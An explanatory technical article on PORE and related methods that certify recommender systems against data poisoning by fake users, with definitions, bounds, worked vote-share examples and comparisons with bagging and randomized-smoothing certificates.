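# Provable robustness certificates for recommender systems against fake users

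## Recommenders, fake users and why some defences come with proofs

A recommender system is software that selects, from a large catalogue, the films, products or videos that a particular person is likely to want. Amazon, YouTube and TikTok all use one. Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which learns from users' recorded behaviour on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will agree again. Anyone who can open an account can contribute data, so an attacker can change what genuine users see by registering fake users and choosing their ratings. This is a form of data poisoning, which means changing a system's behaviour by tampering with the data it learns from. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that up to a stated number of fake users, whatever they rate, can displace at most a certain number of the items on a given user's list.

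### The rating matrix and the top-N list

A recommender starts from a rating matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. Each cell holds the user's score for the item, often from 1 to 5, but most cells are empty because the user hasn't rated the item. MovieLens-1M, a public collection of film ratings that researchers in this field often use, has 6,040 users and 3,952 films, and its one million ratings fill about 4% of the table. Many commercial systems record clicks or purchases instead of scores. In those systems, an empty cell may mean that the user dislikes the item or has never come across it.

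The algorithm estimates how much each user would like the items they have not rated, and shows the user the N items with the highest estimates. This top-N list usually has 10 or 20 items.

To measure quality, researchers hide part of each user's ratings, train on the rest and count how many hidden items the system recommends. In *PORE*, the first work to certify recommenders against fake users, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) hide a quarter of the ratings, or about 41 films for an average MovieLens-1M user. Precision@N is the share of the N recommended items that were hidden, and recall@N is the share of the hidden items that are recommended. If three of ten recommended films are among a user's 41 hidden ones, precision@10 is 0.3 and recall@10 is about 0.07. The hidden items stand in for the ones the user likes, but only approximately, because the split does not separate high ratings from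 low ones. On MovieLens-1M, the two ordinary algorithms that recur in later sections reach a precision@10 of only 0.27 and 0.32.

The first is item-based recommendation. In *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*, Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues compare two items using the scores of users who rated both. Two films count as similar if the same people tend to score them alike. One version of the measure first subtracts each user's average score, to correct for generous and harsh raters. To predict a user's score for a new film, the algorithm averages that user's scores for the most similar films, weighted by similarity. The method needs little computation, and companies use it widely.

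Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) learns from comparisons between pairs of items. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) assumes that a user prefers any item they chose to any item they did not, but makes no assumption about two chosen items or two unchosen ones. In its most common form, the model gives every user and every item a short list of numbers and scores an item for a user by taking the dot product of their lists. The probability that a user prefers item i to item j is a smooth function of the difference between the two scores. Training draws random pairs of one chosen and one unchosen item and adjusts the numbers to make the observed preferences more probable, so the model optimises the ranking directly.

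### What one added row can do

In both algorithms, each user's recommendations depend on all the other users' rows. Jia, Liu and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an example of four genuine users, five items and one recommendation per user. The last row of the table belongs to a fake user.

| User | i1 | i2 | i3 | i4 | i5 | Top item before | Top item after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
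| u1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | | | i5 | **i4** |
| u2 | 4 | | 5 | | | i5 | i5 |
| u3 | | | 5 | 1 | 4 | i1 | **i2** |
| u4 | 4 | 2 | | | 4 | i3 | i3 |
| u5 (fake) | | 4 | 5 | 4 | | | |

The recommendations for u1 and u3 change even though neither user has changed their own ratings. The published example doesn't specify an algorithm, but a simple version of item-based recommendation (cosine similarity and a weighted sum, without the final division) reproduces both changes. For u1, adding the fake row lowers the score of i5 from 5.2 to 4.6 and raises the score of i4 from 2.9 to 5.6. The recommendations for u2 and u4 stay the same. Because the same attack can affect some users and not others, certificates are computed separately for each user.

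An untargeted attack degrades recommendations in general, which lowers precision and recall. An attacker might use one to drive customers away from a rival platform. A targeted attack promotes or demotes chosen items. Researchers usually measure its success by the hit ratio, the share of genuine users whose recommendations include the promoted item. A targeted attack can succeed while overall precision hardly changes.

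The commercial motive for fake reviews is clear. The survey *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) cites a BBC report that false online reviews could affect £23 billion of British consumer spending. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) cites Amazon's undertakings to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority to curb fake reviews, as well as research on the market for fake reviews and accounts.

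The number of accounts an attacker needs is less settled. Earlier research put it at 1% or more of a platform's users, or at least 10,000 accounts on a platform of a million. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, report gains in exposure at 0.05%, or 500 accounts on the same platform. In their test on Amazon book data, a target book that had been on nobody's top-20 list reached the lists of 0.38% of the targeted users with five fake users, and 1.14% with ten. These are small audiences, but an earlier attack with the same numbers of fake users achieved nothing on the same recommender. Their MovieLens-1M result at 0.05% is weaker evidence. That attack used a single account, and the reported rise, from 5.8% to 6.2%, is smaller than the difference between their two measurements of the same recommender without any attack.

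The effect is clearer with a larger budget. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, added 60 fake users, 1% of the total, to MovieLens-1M. Against BPR, the most effective attack they tried raised the share of genuine users who saw at least one of five target films in their top 20 from 2.9% to 4.5%. Both papers study promotion, so their figures give little idea of how far the same number of fake users could lower precision for everyone.

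### Defences that rest on tests

Most defences against fake users are empirical, meaning that the evidence for them is that they have withstood the attacks tried in tests. These defences fall into two families.

One family of defences tries to find fake users and remove them, or reduce their weight, before training. A detector computes features of each user's row of ratings and looks for outliers. One common feature measures how far an account's ratings lie from each item's average, with extra weight on items that few people have rated. Another measures how closely the account resembles its nearest neighbours. This approach works only if fake rows differ statistically from genuine ones, and an attacker who knows or guesses a feature can choose ratings that keep it within the normal range.

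Detectors also flag some genuine customers, whose ratings then no longer count. According to *SemanticShield* (2025), existing detectors have high false-positive rates and depend on prior assumptions that newer attacks escape. Newer detectors use language models, which bring general knowledge to the task and, according to Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, recognise some kinds of fraud without labelled examples. Attackers have the same technology, and Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, describe a coordinated group of AI agents whose campaigns weaken representative detectors. There is probably a limit to what detection can do, since a fake user who behaves exactly like a real one leaves nothing to detect, and *Auditing Representation-Space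 Fraud Detection* (2026) confirms that detectors run into this limit.

The other family of defences changes the training so that the recommender performs acceptably even if some fake users get through. Adversarial training, for example, adds small disturbances while the model learns, so that the finished model tolerates them. This tolerance is reliable for disturbances like those used in training, but an attacker can look for others and test them on a copy of the defended system until one works.

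Xie and colleagues tested one detector and two robust-training methods against their attack on MovieLens-1M. In one configuration, with BPR as the recommender and no defence, 1.81% of users saw a target film in their top 10. The detector reduced this to 1.62%, and the better training method reduced it to 1.46%. Judging from the percentage gains the paper reports, the figure without any attack would have been about 1.1%, so the best defence undid roughly half of the attacker's gain. That reduction is useful, but a platform cannot predict from it how well the next attack will work. Jia, Liu and colleagues describe the result as an endless game of cat and mouse, in which attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other's known methods.

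### Certificates, and the case of a classifier

Zhang and colleagues define a robust recommender as one whose performance changes by no more than a set tolerance under every disturbance of the training data up to a set size. Experiments can test only some of these disturbances, because there are too many ways to fill in even one fake user's ratings. A certificate therefore requires a proof that covers every disturbance up to the set size. The proof can use the number of fake users but cannot assume anything about their ratings.

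The simplest argument of this kind comes from classifiers, programs that give each input a single label, such as the digit shown in a picture. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) applies it to bagging, which draws many small random samples from the training data, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote on the label. If only a few training examples are bad, most samples contain none of them, and the models trained on those clean samples vote as they would have without the attack.

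The main test case is MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Suppose an attacker corrupts 100 of the images and each model trains on 100 random draws. The chance that a sample misses every corrupted image is (1 − 100/60,000)^100, or about 84.6%, so the attacker can influence about 15.4% of the votes. In the worst case, the attacker moves all of these votes from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by about 31 percentage points. If the winner led by more than that, the prediction stays the same whatever the attacker did to the 100 images.

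In general, with n training examples, s draws per model and e corrupted examples, the winning label is safe as long as

winner's vote share − runner-up's vote share > 2 × [1 − (1 − e/n)^s]

If 70% of the models vote for the right digit in a picture and 20% vote for the runner-up, the formula guarantees a correct prediction with up to 172 corrupted images. An attacker who can only add examples, such as fake users, has less power because every original example remains available for sampling. For the same picture, the guarantee then holds for up to 243 additions.

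There is also a proof that, apart from rounding, this bound cannot be improved without assuming something about how the individual models learn. For any larger number of bad examples, an attacker could exploit some learning method consistent with the same votes. The proof constructs that method as a worst case, so a real neural network may resist far more corruption than the bound guarantees. The proof does not establish how much more.

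With 1,000 models and 100 corrupted images, bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST, which is the share of test images that the vote labelled correctly and the proof covered. On an easier task with only two digits and 50 corrupted images, earlier certified methods had a certified accuracy of zero, while bagging reached 96.95%. Larger samples make each model more accurate, but they are also more likely to contain a bad example. Increasing the sample size therefore raises accuracy without an attack but makes the guarantee weaken faster as the number of bad examples grows.

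### Why a recommender is harder

The idea is easy to apply to recommender systems. A user's row replaces a training example, an item replaces a label, and each model votes for the items it would recommend. However, the original guarantee is poorly suited to recommendation.

A classifier has one right answer, so the proof only has to protect first place. But a recommender could correctly suggest any of 41 hidden films to the average MovieLens-1M user, and the votes are spread across those films and thousands of other titles. The leading film may be barely ahead of the second. If an attack swaps the two, the user loses nothing, but the swap would count as a failure under a proof about first place.

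A recommender also outputs a list, so a film stays in the top 10 as long as fewer than ten others rank above it, even if one of them is the strongest rival from outside the set of good films. To clear the good films out of the list, an attacker must lift several rivals at once, and when each model names a single item, a vote that lifts one rival cannot lift another. A proof that compares each good film separately with its strongest rival ignores this constraint and in effect lets the attacker use the same votes several times.

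Jia, Liu and colleagues extended the classifier guarantee to recommenders in this item-by-item way, as a baseline for their own method, PORE. On MovieLens-10M, a set of about ten million ratings, the baseline certified nothing once a single fake user had joined. PORE uses the same vote but a different proof.

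## What the guarantee says and what it leaves out

PORE guarantees that at least a certain number of items from a set worth protecting will appear on a particular user's recommendation list, as long as the number of fake users stays within a given limit.

### The promise and the attacker

Let M be the rating matrix of the genuine users. Jia and colleagues write L(M, e) for the set of all matrices an attacker can produce by adding at most e rows to M. The attacker leaves the genuine rows unchanged and can fill each cell in an added row with any permitted rating or leave it empty. On MovieLens-1M, each cell has six possible states (empty, or a score from 1 to 5), so one fake user can fill in the 3,952 cells in 6^3,952 ways, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

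Now take a user u and a reference set I_u, the items worth protecting. Let A(M′, u) be the top-N list that algorithm A gives to u after training on the matrix M′. The algorithm is (e, r)-provably robust for u if

min over all M′ in L(M, e) of |I_u ∩ A(M′, u)| ≥ r

The left-hand side is the overlap between the reference set and the list under the worst possible attack. PORE's theorem, explained in the next section, gives a value of r for which the guarantee holds, called the certified intersection size. This number cannot exceed N or the size of the reference set. The true minimum overlap cannot rise as e grows, because a larger budget also allows every smaller attack.

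Any successful attack gives an upper bound on r. In the five-item example above, one fake row changed u1's only recommendation from i5 to i4, so it is impossible to prove that this algorithm keeps i5 on u1's list when one fake user joins. The true minimum lies between the certified r and the value found by an attack, so the gap between them is the most by which the certificate can understate that minimum.

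The attacker in this model knows every genuine rating, the algorithm and its parameters. This knowledge doesn't affect L(M, e), because the minimum already includes any row that an attacker without it might submit by chance. The assumption that fake users can rate as many items as they like is more questionable. On MovieLens-100k, a smaller dataset with 943 users and 1,682 films, a fake user who rated everything would contribute as many ratings as 16 average users. Jia and colleagues concede that such accounts are easy to detect. In *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) adopt PORE's guarantee for recommenders but cap the number of ratings per fake user, and they call the unlimited attacker exaggerated.

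The only limit on PORE's attacker is the number of fake accounts, e, which the operator has to choose. The certificate does not estimate how many fake users a platform has or will have. The attack sizes in the previous section, 0.05% and 1% of all users, correspond to 3 and 60 accounts on MovieLens-1M, and a certificate for 3 accounts does not cover an attack with 60.

### Stability and quality

The theorem works for any reference set, and Jia and colleagues propose two.

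If the reference set is the top-N list that the user would receive without an attack, r measures stability. With N = 10 and r = 8, an attacker can displace at most two of the ten items. Measuring stability doesn't require the operator to know whether the user likes any of the ten.

If the reference set is the user's held-out test items, r measures quality. It then gives minimum values for the usual performance measures:

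- certified precision@N = r / N
- certified recall@N = r / |test items|
- certified F1@N = 2r / (|test items| + N)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low.

The average MovieLens-1M user from the previous section has 41 held-out films, three of which appear in the top 10 without an attack. Suppose the calculation for five fake users gives r = 2.

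| | Held-out films in the top 10 | Precision@10 | Recall@10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 | 0.30 | 0.073 | 0.118 |
| Guaranteed with up to five fake users | at least 2 | 0.20 | 0.049 | 0.078 |

The two films do not have to be among the original three. If an attack replaces one held-out film with another, the stability measure records a loss but the quality measure does not.

A stability certificate alone guarantees less about quality. If the same user has a stability certificate of r = 8, the two displaced films could both be held-out ones, so only one of the original three is guaranteed to remain. At r = 7, none is guaranteed. An operator who cares about quality should therefore calculate r for the held-out films directly.

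Some users have few held-out films, and a user with four cannot have a certified precision@10 above 0.4, however robust the system is. The stability measure, which guarantees that r of the original N items remain, avoids this problem. Jia and colleagues put it first in their abstract, but they report only certified precision, recall and F1 in their experiments.

The published figures are averages over all genuine users, and they are pessimistic in one respect because the minimum in the definition is taken separately for each user. The worst matrix for one user need not be the worst for another. In a real attack, five fake accounts would have to use one set of ratings against everyone, but the calculation in effect allows them a different set for each user. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) explicitly makes the same assumption for its certified classifiers, that the attacker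 can use the whole attack budget again on each test input. The average is still a valid lower bound for any single attack, but the true worst case for the platform as a whole may be considerably better.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The definition counts the items in a set regardless of their order. An attack that moves a user's favourite film from first place to tenth leaves r unchanged, even if the user only looks at the top of the page.

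The certificate also does not identify which items will stay on the list. With r = 8, any two of the ten might drop out. An operator concerned about a particular film can make it the only item in the reference set, and r = 1 then means that the film stays on the list.

The certificate also does not restrict which items fill the places it leaves open. A stability certificate of r = 9 out of 10 leaves one place open, which is enough for an attacker to promote one film. Proving a limit on how many users see a promoted item would require a different theorem, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

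The set L(M, e) contains only matrices in which every genuine row is unchanged, so the certificate does not apply if an attacker hijacks existing accounts, pays real customers to change their ratings, or gets accounts deleted. The bagging guarantee for classifiers covers such changes, but it covers fewer alterations than additions because altering an example amounts to deleting one and inserting another.

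Ordinary growth also limits the guarantee. The proof does not distinguish fake newcomers from honest ones, so a certificate for e = 10 covers ten new accounts of any kind. If ten real customers register the next day, they use up the whole budget. The certificate also lapses when existing users rate more films, because the genuine rows then differ from those in M. The operator of a live platform would have to recalculate certificates regularly.

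Finally, the guarantee is not quite certain. PORE estimates votes from a random sample of base recommenders, so Jia and colleagues state the result with probability at least 1 − α. Their default α is 0.001, so the chance that one or more users have a wrong r is at most 0.1%. Sampling is the only source of this uncertainty. If the estimates are right, the bound holds against every attack within the budget.

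### When the matrix already contains fake users

PORE's algorithm requires a clean rating matrix as input. Jia and colleagues say this matrix may be a sample from the clean data distribution, but they do not explain how an operator would obtain one. If anyone can join the platform, its complete matrix may already contain the fake users that the certificate is meant to guard against. Using only ratings from long-standing accounts with verified purchases might be a reasonable approximation.

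Suppose an operator's matrix already contains 20 fake users and the operator computes a certificate for e = 10. The certificate is still valid, but it applies to the contaminated matrix in place of M and covers ten further accounts. This is still useful for a genuine user, whose precision@N on held-out films will not fall below r/N if ten more fake users arrive. The average over users is less reliable because an operator who can't identify the fake users can't exclude their rows from it.

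The stability measure's reference set is now a list that the 20 fake users have helped to shape. If they have got a film onto that list, the measure perversely counts keeping it there as robustness.

The operator would rather know whether the list would be the same if the fake users had never joined. The clean matrix is the observed matrix with some unknown rows removed, so a proof would have to cover deletions, but L(M, e) contains only matrices made by adding rows to M.

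Bagging's guarantee covers deletions. Jia and colleagues define the distance between two training sets as the size of the larger set minus the number of examples they share. This distance is the same in both directions, so a certificate that starts from the contaminated data and holds up to distance e also extends to the clean data if the two sets are within e of each other. Nobody has to work out which examples are bad.

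The digit picture from the previous section illustrates the arithmetic, if its votes now come from data that may already be contaminated. Removing e images means discarding every model that drew at least one of them, and in the worst case all the discarded votes were for the winner. The label is safe as long as

winner's vote share − runner-up's vote share > 1 − (1 − e/n)^s

If the lead is 50 percentage points, the operator can conclude that removing any 414 or fewer images from the data would not change the label. A platform with uncertain data needs this kind of guarantee. In the bagging experiments, certified accuracy was also higher against deletions than against insertions or modifications.

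An attacker cannot make this test issue a false certificate if the number of bad examples is within the budget. If removing those examples would change the winner, the lead is too small to pass the test. The attacker can only prevent the operator from getting a certificate.

For a recommender, the equivalent statement would be that at least r of the ten items on today's list would still be there if up to e of the current accounts had never existed. Jia and colleagues do not derive such a bound for PORE. Deriving one should be possible, because a base recommender whose training group contains no fake users gives the same recommendations whether or not the rest of the matrix contains any. The operator would still have to assume a maximum number of fake users. A low r would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean either that an attack has succeeded or that the votes are close.

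### The ensemble in the proof and the ensemble in service

PORE trains many base recommenders, each on a random group of s users, and ranks items by vote share, the fraction of base recommenders that recommend the item. The theorem defines this fraction over all possible base recommenders, one for each possible group of s users. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users, which gives about 10^747 possible groups of 500. The experiments train only 100,000 base recommenders.

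The system uses the sample both to estimate the ideal vote shares and to produce the list that the user sees. The calculation of r uses confidence intervals to allow for sampling error in the estimates, but the system makes no such allowance when it produces the list. The guarantee of r items applies to the list that all 10^747 base recommenders would produce together, which nobody can compute.

The ideal list and the sampled list can differ when items have similar vote shares. Suppose that, after an attack, the tenth film on the ideal list has a vote share of 2.10% and the eleventh has 2.05%. In a sample of 100,000 base recommenders, they would receive 2,100 and 2,050 votes on average, but the difference would typically vary by more than 60 votes, so the wrong film would take the last place about one time in five. With 1,000 base recommenders, the number that Jia and colleagues use for the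 larger MovieLens-10M, the two films would be nearly equally likely to take it. If the ideal list contained exactly the r films that the certificate guarantees, and the tenth film was one of them, losing it would leave the user with fewer than r.

In practice the shortfall is probably small. It matters only if an attack pushes the ideal list close to the certified minimum, and real attacks may not do that. But Jia and colleagues find that a small number of base recommenders is enough for good recommendations when there is no attack, so operators may be tempted to certify with a large sample and serve users with a small one, which would increase the shortfall.

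Other certified methods handle this problem by abstaining when the vote is close. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classify an image by adding random noise to it many times and taking the most common answer. They cannot compute the ideal vote over all possible noise either, so their procedure returns an answer only if a statistical test shows that the leading answer's margin is unlikely to be due to chance. Any answer it returns matches the ideal vote with probability at least 1 − α.

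*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) extends the test to lists. The method compares each of the top k labels with the next one in the ranking and abstains if any comparison is inconclusive. This would be too strict for a recommender. At α = 0.001, the tenth film in the example would need a lead of about 210 votes over the eleventh, but its expected lead is 50. The other nine comparisons would also have to succeed. A shop has to show recommendations even when two films are close, and PORE has no option to abstain.

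A less strict check is the simple abstention test in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), which runs the certificate with an attack budget of zero. For PORE, the operator could set e = 0 and use the served list as the reference set. The result would be the number of served items that belong to the ideal list, at a stated level of confidence. The same votes would both choose the list and test it, so the calculation would have to allow for errors in both directions for every item. If nine of ten served films belong to the ideal list, and the certificate guarantees seven reference films on the ideal list, then at least six of those seven are on the served list.

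Levine and Feizi avoid the problem entirely by proving their guarantee for the finite ensemble they actually use. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k separate parts based only on the example itself, and one classifier trains on each part with a fixed random seed. Adding or removing an example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. If 700 classifiers vote for the winning label and 200 for the runner-up, the result is certain not to change under up to 249 additions or deletions. With 3,000 parts, the method certifies half of the MNIST test images against 509 additions or deletions. Because it covers deletions, it also works when the training data may already be contaminated.

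This design does not transfer directly to PORE, because each of PORE's base recommenders serves only the users in its own training group. If the groups did not overlap, each user would have only one recommender voting on their recommendations. To use this design, PORE would need a base algorithm that can serve users it was not trained on. Item-based recommendation could probably do this, because it can learn which films are similar from one group of users and apply those similarities to anyone's ratings.

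## How voting over random groups of users produces a guarantee

PORE's guarantee comes from counting the votes that fake users can influence. Fake users can influence a base recommender only if its training group contains at least one of them. The number of such recommenders depends on the number of fake users, but not on their ratings. The theorem compares the votes these recommenders can cast with the votes the good items already have.

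### The vote

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw s different users at random from the rating matrix and keep only their rows.
2. Train a base recommender on those rows, using any recommendation algorithm.
3. Let it vote for N′ items for each user in the group. Users outside the group get no votes from it.
4. Repeat with new random groups.
5. For each user, recommend the N items with the largest vote shares.

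The number of items each base recommender votes for per user (N′) is set separately from the length of the combined list (N). By default, Jia and colleagues use N′ = 1 and N = 10.

A group of s users drawn from n includes a particular user with probability s/n. A base recommender votes only on behalf of users in its own group, so no item's vote share for that user can exceed s/n. This maximum is 21.2% with groups of 200 on MovieLens-100k (943 users) and 8.3% with groups of 500 on MovieLens-1M. A user's vote shares add up to at most N′ × s/n. These low shares don't affect the recommendations, which depend only on the order of the items.

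Jia and colleagues illustrate the vote in their slides with the five-item example from the first section and groups of two users. The base recommenders trained on {u1, u3} and {u2, u3} both recommend item i1 to u3, and the one trained on u3 and the fake user u5 recommends i2. Item i1 wins by two votes to one, whereas the single recommender trained on all five rows switched its recommendation for u3 to i2.

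The base recommenders can use different algorithms. An operator can pick one at random from a set each time, because the theorem also covers randomized algorithms. But each base recommender must vote for items rather than contribute its predicted scores. If PORE added up scores, one contaminated recommender could outweigh many clean ones by giving an item an enormous score. With votes, its influence on a user's list is limited to N′ votes.

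### Clean and contaminated groups

The example has four genuine users, who form six groups of two. The fake user adds four more groups, one with each genuine user, which makes ten. The six original groups still contain the same rows, so base recommenders trained on them vote as they did before. However, these six groups are now only six tenths of all possible groups.

In general, write C(n, s) for the number of ways to choose s users from n. All C(n, s) clean groups survive the arrival of e fake users, but the total rises to C(n + e, s). The clean share of all groups is

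q = C(n, s) / C(n + e, s)

With groups of 200 users on MovieLens-100k, one fake user appears in about a fifth of all groups, which reduces q to 78.8%. Two reduce it to 62.1%.

This dilution limits how much a good item can lose. Suppose an item has vote share p before the attack. In the worst case, every contaminated group votes against it, but it keeps all its votes from clean groups, so its share after the attack is at least q × p.

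A rival item also keeps its votes from clean groups, and in the worst case it gains a vote from every contaminated group that includes the user. The user appears in a fraction s/(n + e) of all groups after the attack, and the clean groups that include the user make up q × s/n. The difference between these two fractions is the most that a rival can gain. If its original share was p, its new share is at most

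q × p + s/(n + e) − q × s/n

Both limits contain the factor q, so dividing them by q makes them easier to compare. The good item then counts with its original share, and the rival counts with its original share plus

σ = (s/(n + e)) × C(n + e, s)/C(n, s) − s/n

σ is the number of contaminated groups that include the user, divided by the number of groups that existed before the attack. In the example with four genuine users, u3 shares one contaminated group with the fake user, and there were six groups originally, so σ is 1/6. The formula gives the same answer: (2/5) × (10/6) − 2/4 = 1/6.

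For a single fake user, the formula simplifies to s(s − 1)/(n(n + 1 − s)), which is 0.057 for groups of 200 on MovieLens-100k. Each additional fake user raises σ by more than the last because the number of possible groups grows multiplicatively. The second adds 0.072 and the sixth adds 0.184.

### Rivals have to share the attacker's votes

If a good item's share exceeds a rival's share by more than σ, that rival cannot overtake it. This test is valid but much too cautious for a list, because the attacker has to lift several rivals above the good item and cannot use the same vote for all of them.

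Take N′ = 1, so that each contaminated group has one vote to cast for the user, and consider any c rivals. Their combined gain is at most σ, so their average adjusted share after the attack is at most

(sum of their original shares + σ) / c

The weakest of the c rivals has at most their average share. For all c rivals to overtake the good item, their average share must therefore be at least as large as the good item's share. Considering the rivals together reduces the attacker's allowance from σ to σ/c per rival.

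If each base recommender votes for N′ items, the rivals' combined gain can be as large as N′ × σ. A single rival can gain at most σ, since a base recommender can't vote for the same item twice. When N′ is at least the number of rivals the attacker has to lift, the base recommender for one contaminated group can vote for all of them, so considering the rivals jointly has no advantage over testing the weakest one alone.

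### The theorem and why it holds

Take a reference set, such as the user's held-out test items, and a candidate value r. The theorem uses the following quantities:

- g_r is the r-th largest vote share among the reference items.
- w = N − r + 1 is the number of other items on a list that contains only r − 1 reference items.
- b_1 ≤ b_2 ≤ … ≤ b_w are the w largest vote shares among items outside the reference set, from smallest to largest.

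At least r reference items stay on the user's list, whatever the e fake users rate, if

g_r > min{ b_1 + σ, min over c = 1, …, w of (b_1 + … + b_c + N′σ)/c }

The certified intersection size is the largest r that passes this test, or zero if none does.

The published version also rounds each share to a whole number of groups, in the direction unfavourable to the operator, but there are so many possible groups that this makes no visible difference. PORE can only estimate the shares from a sample, so in practice g_r is a lower bound on a good item's share and each b is an upper bound on a rival item's share.

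The proof starts from the assumption that some attack succeeds, leaving fewer than r reference items on the list. At least one of the r reference items that had the largest shares before the attack must then be missing from the list. Its share was originally at least g_r, so it is still at least q × g_r.

The list has N places and at most r − 1 of them hold reference items, so at least w other items are on it. Each must have a vote share at least as large as the missing item's, so the attack must have raised the shares of w of them to at least q × g_r. If the inequality holds, the contaminated groups do not have enough votes to do that, so no such attack exists.

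The formula assumes that the attacker chooses the w rivals with the most votes, since these are closest to the required level. All w must reach that level, so the formula uses the c rivals among them with the fewest votes, which are furthest from it. Each value of c gives a limit, and the formula uses the strongest one.

### A worked example

The vote shares in this example are invented. Suppose a recommender has 943 genuine users, as MovieLens-100k does, with s = 200, N = 10 and N′ = 1. For one user, three held-out test items have vote shares of 0.060, 0.040 and 0.020. The ten strongest rivals have 0.020, 0.015, 0.012, 0.010, 0.008, 0.006, 0.005, 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002. These 13 shares total 0.205, within the limit of 0.212. All three test items are in the top ten without an attack.

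With one fake user and r = 3, an attacker who wants fewer than three test items on the list must raise the shares of eight rivals to at least that of the third test item, 0.020. The eight strongest rivals have shares from 0.020 down to 0.004. The tightest limit comes from the seven weakest of these, whose shares add up to 0.060. The attack can raise that total by at most σ = 0.057, so their average can reach at most (0.060 + 0.057)/7, or about 0.0167. This is below 0.020, so all three test items are certified.

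With two fake users, σ rises to 0.129. The strongest limit now comes from all eight rivals and is (0.080 + 0.129)/8, or about 0.026, so the third test item no longer passes. For r = 2, the attacker has to lift nine rivals to 0.040, but their average can reach only (0.083 + 0.129)/9, or about 0.024, so two test items are still certified.

The full results are:

| Fake users (e) | Clean groups (q) | σ | Certified r | Certified precision@10 |
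|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 0.057 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 62.1% | 0.129 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 49.0% | 0.219 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 38.6% | 0.334 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 30.5% | 0.480 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 24.1% | 0.664 | 0 | 0 |

Jia and colleagues explain PORE with the intuition that a small random group probably contains only genuine users. But the guarantee can hold even when most groups contain fake users. In the example, five fake users leave fewer than a third of the groups clean, but one test item is still certified because the attacker has to divide the votes from the other groups among ten rival items.

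The same results follow from counting the votes an attack would need. To lift a rival from 0.004 to 0.020, an attacker must add 0.016 to its share. Rivals already at the required level need no increase. The attacker can break a guarantee only if σ is at least as large as the sum of the increases needed to break it.

| Guarantee to break | Rivals to lift | Required share | Total cost | Guarantee holds up to |
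|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 3 | 8 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 1 fake user |
| r = 2 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.277 | 3 fake users |
| r = 1 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.515 | 5 fake users |

The number of fake users an attacker needs rises steeply as r falls, because the attacker must lift more rival items and raise each one further. A certificate for one very popular good item can therefore still hold with several more fake users than it takes to invalidate the certificates for the others.

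The guarantee also depends on the reference set. If it is the user's original top-10 list, the same votes and a single fake user give r = 5. The items in the lower half of the list have few votes, and the items just below them have almost as many, so an attacker can swap them easily. All three test items are safe even though up to half of the list might change.

The guarantee also depends on how many items each base recommender votes for. If the same shares came from base recommenders with two votes each, one fake user would give the contaminated groups 2σ, or 0.113, to distribute. This exceeds the required 0.080, so r would fall from 3 to 2. In practice, the shares also change when each base recommender votes for more items, so the comparison is less simple.

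### What testing rivals one at a time would certify

The guarantee for classifiers ensures that a label stays ahead of its strongest rival. In the example, with PORE's σ, this rule requires a test item's share to exceed 0.020 + 0.057 = 0.077. The highest share of any test item is 0.060, so the rule gives no guarantee against even one fake user.

Part of this loss comes from comparing the good item with the wrong rival. A top-10 list has room for the item and nine rivals, so the item only has to stay ahead of the tenth-strongest rival. That rival can reach 0.002 + 0.057 = 0.059, just below 0.060. With this correction, the rule certifies one test item against one fake user, while the joint calculation certifies three. Against two fake users, the corrected rule certifies no items and the joint calculation certifies two.

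The baseline that Jia and colleagues tested against PORE is also limited by its formula, which comes from the bagging certificate of Jia and colleagues, where every model votes on every picture. For one added example, the formula requires a lead of more than (1 + 1/n)^s − 1, which is 0.236 in this setting. If users outside a group get no votes, as in PORE, no item can have a share above 0.212, so no item can reach the required lead.

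The formula can never certify an item once a fake user has joined, because the required lead is always at least s/n and no vote share can exceed s/n. This would explain why the baseline certified nothing on MovieLens-10M. The comparison with PORE therefore overstates the benefit of considering rivals jointly, since a baseline that counted only the groups containing the user would already do better.

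### The Neyman–Pearson argument

The counting argument above is enough to understand the theorem. The published proof derives the same limits from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Suppose a test has to decide which of two distributions an observation came from. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the best test raises the alarm for the outcomes that are most probable under the second distribution relative to the first.

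A certificate uses the same idea to find the worst case. The two distributions describe random samples before and after an attack. The operator knows what share of the samples before the attack produce a vote for an item, but not which samples they are. The worst case is the assignment of votes to samples that matches this share and makes the share after the attack as low as possible for a good item, or as high as possible for a rival.

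*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way to find this arrangement. The method divides the possible samples into regions where the ratio between the two probabilities is constant, sorts the regions by that ratio, and fills them with votes in order until it has used up the known share.

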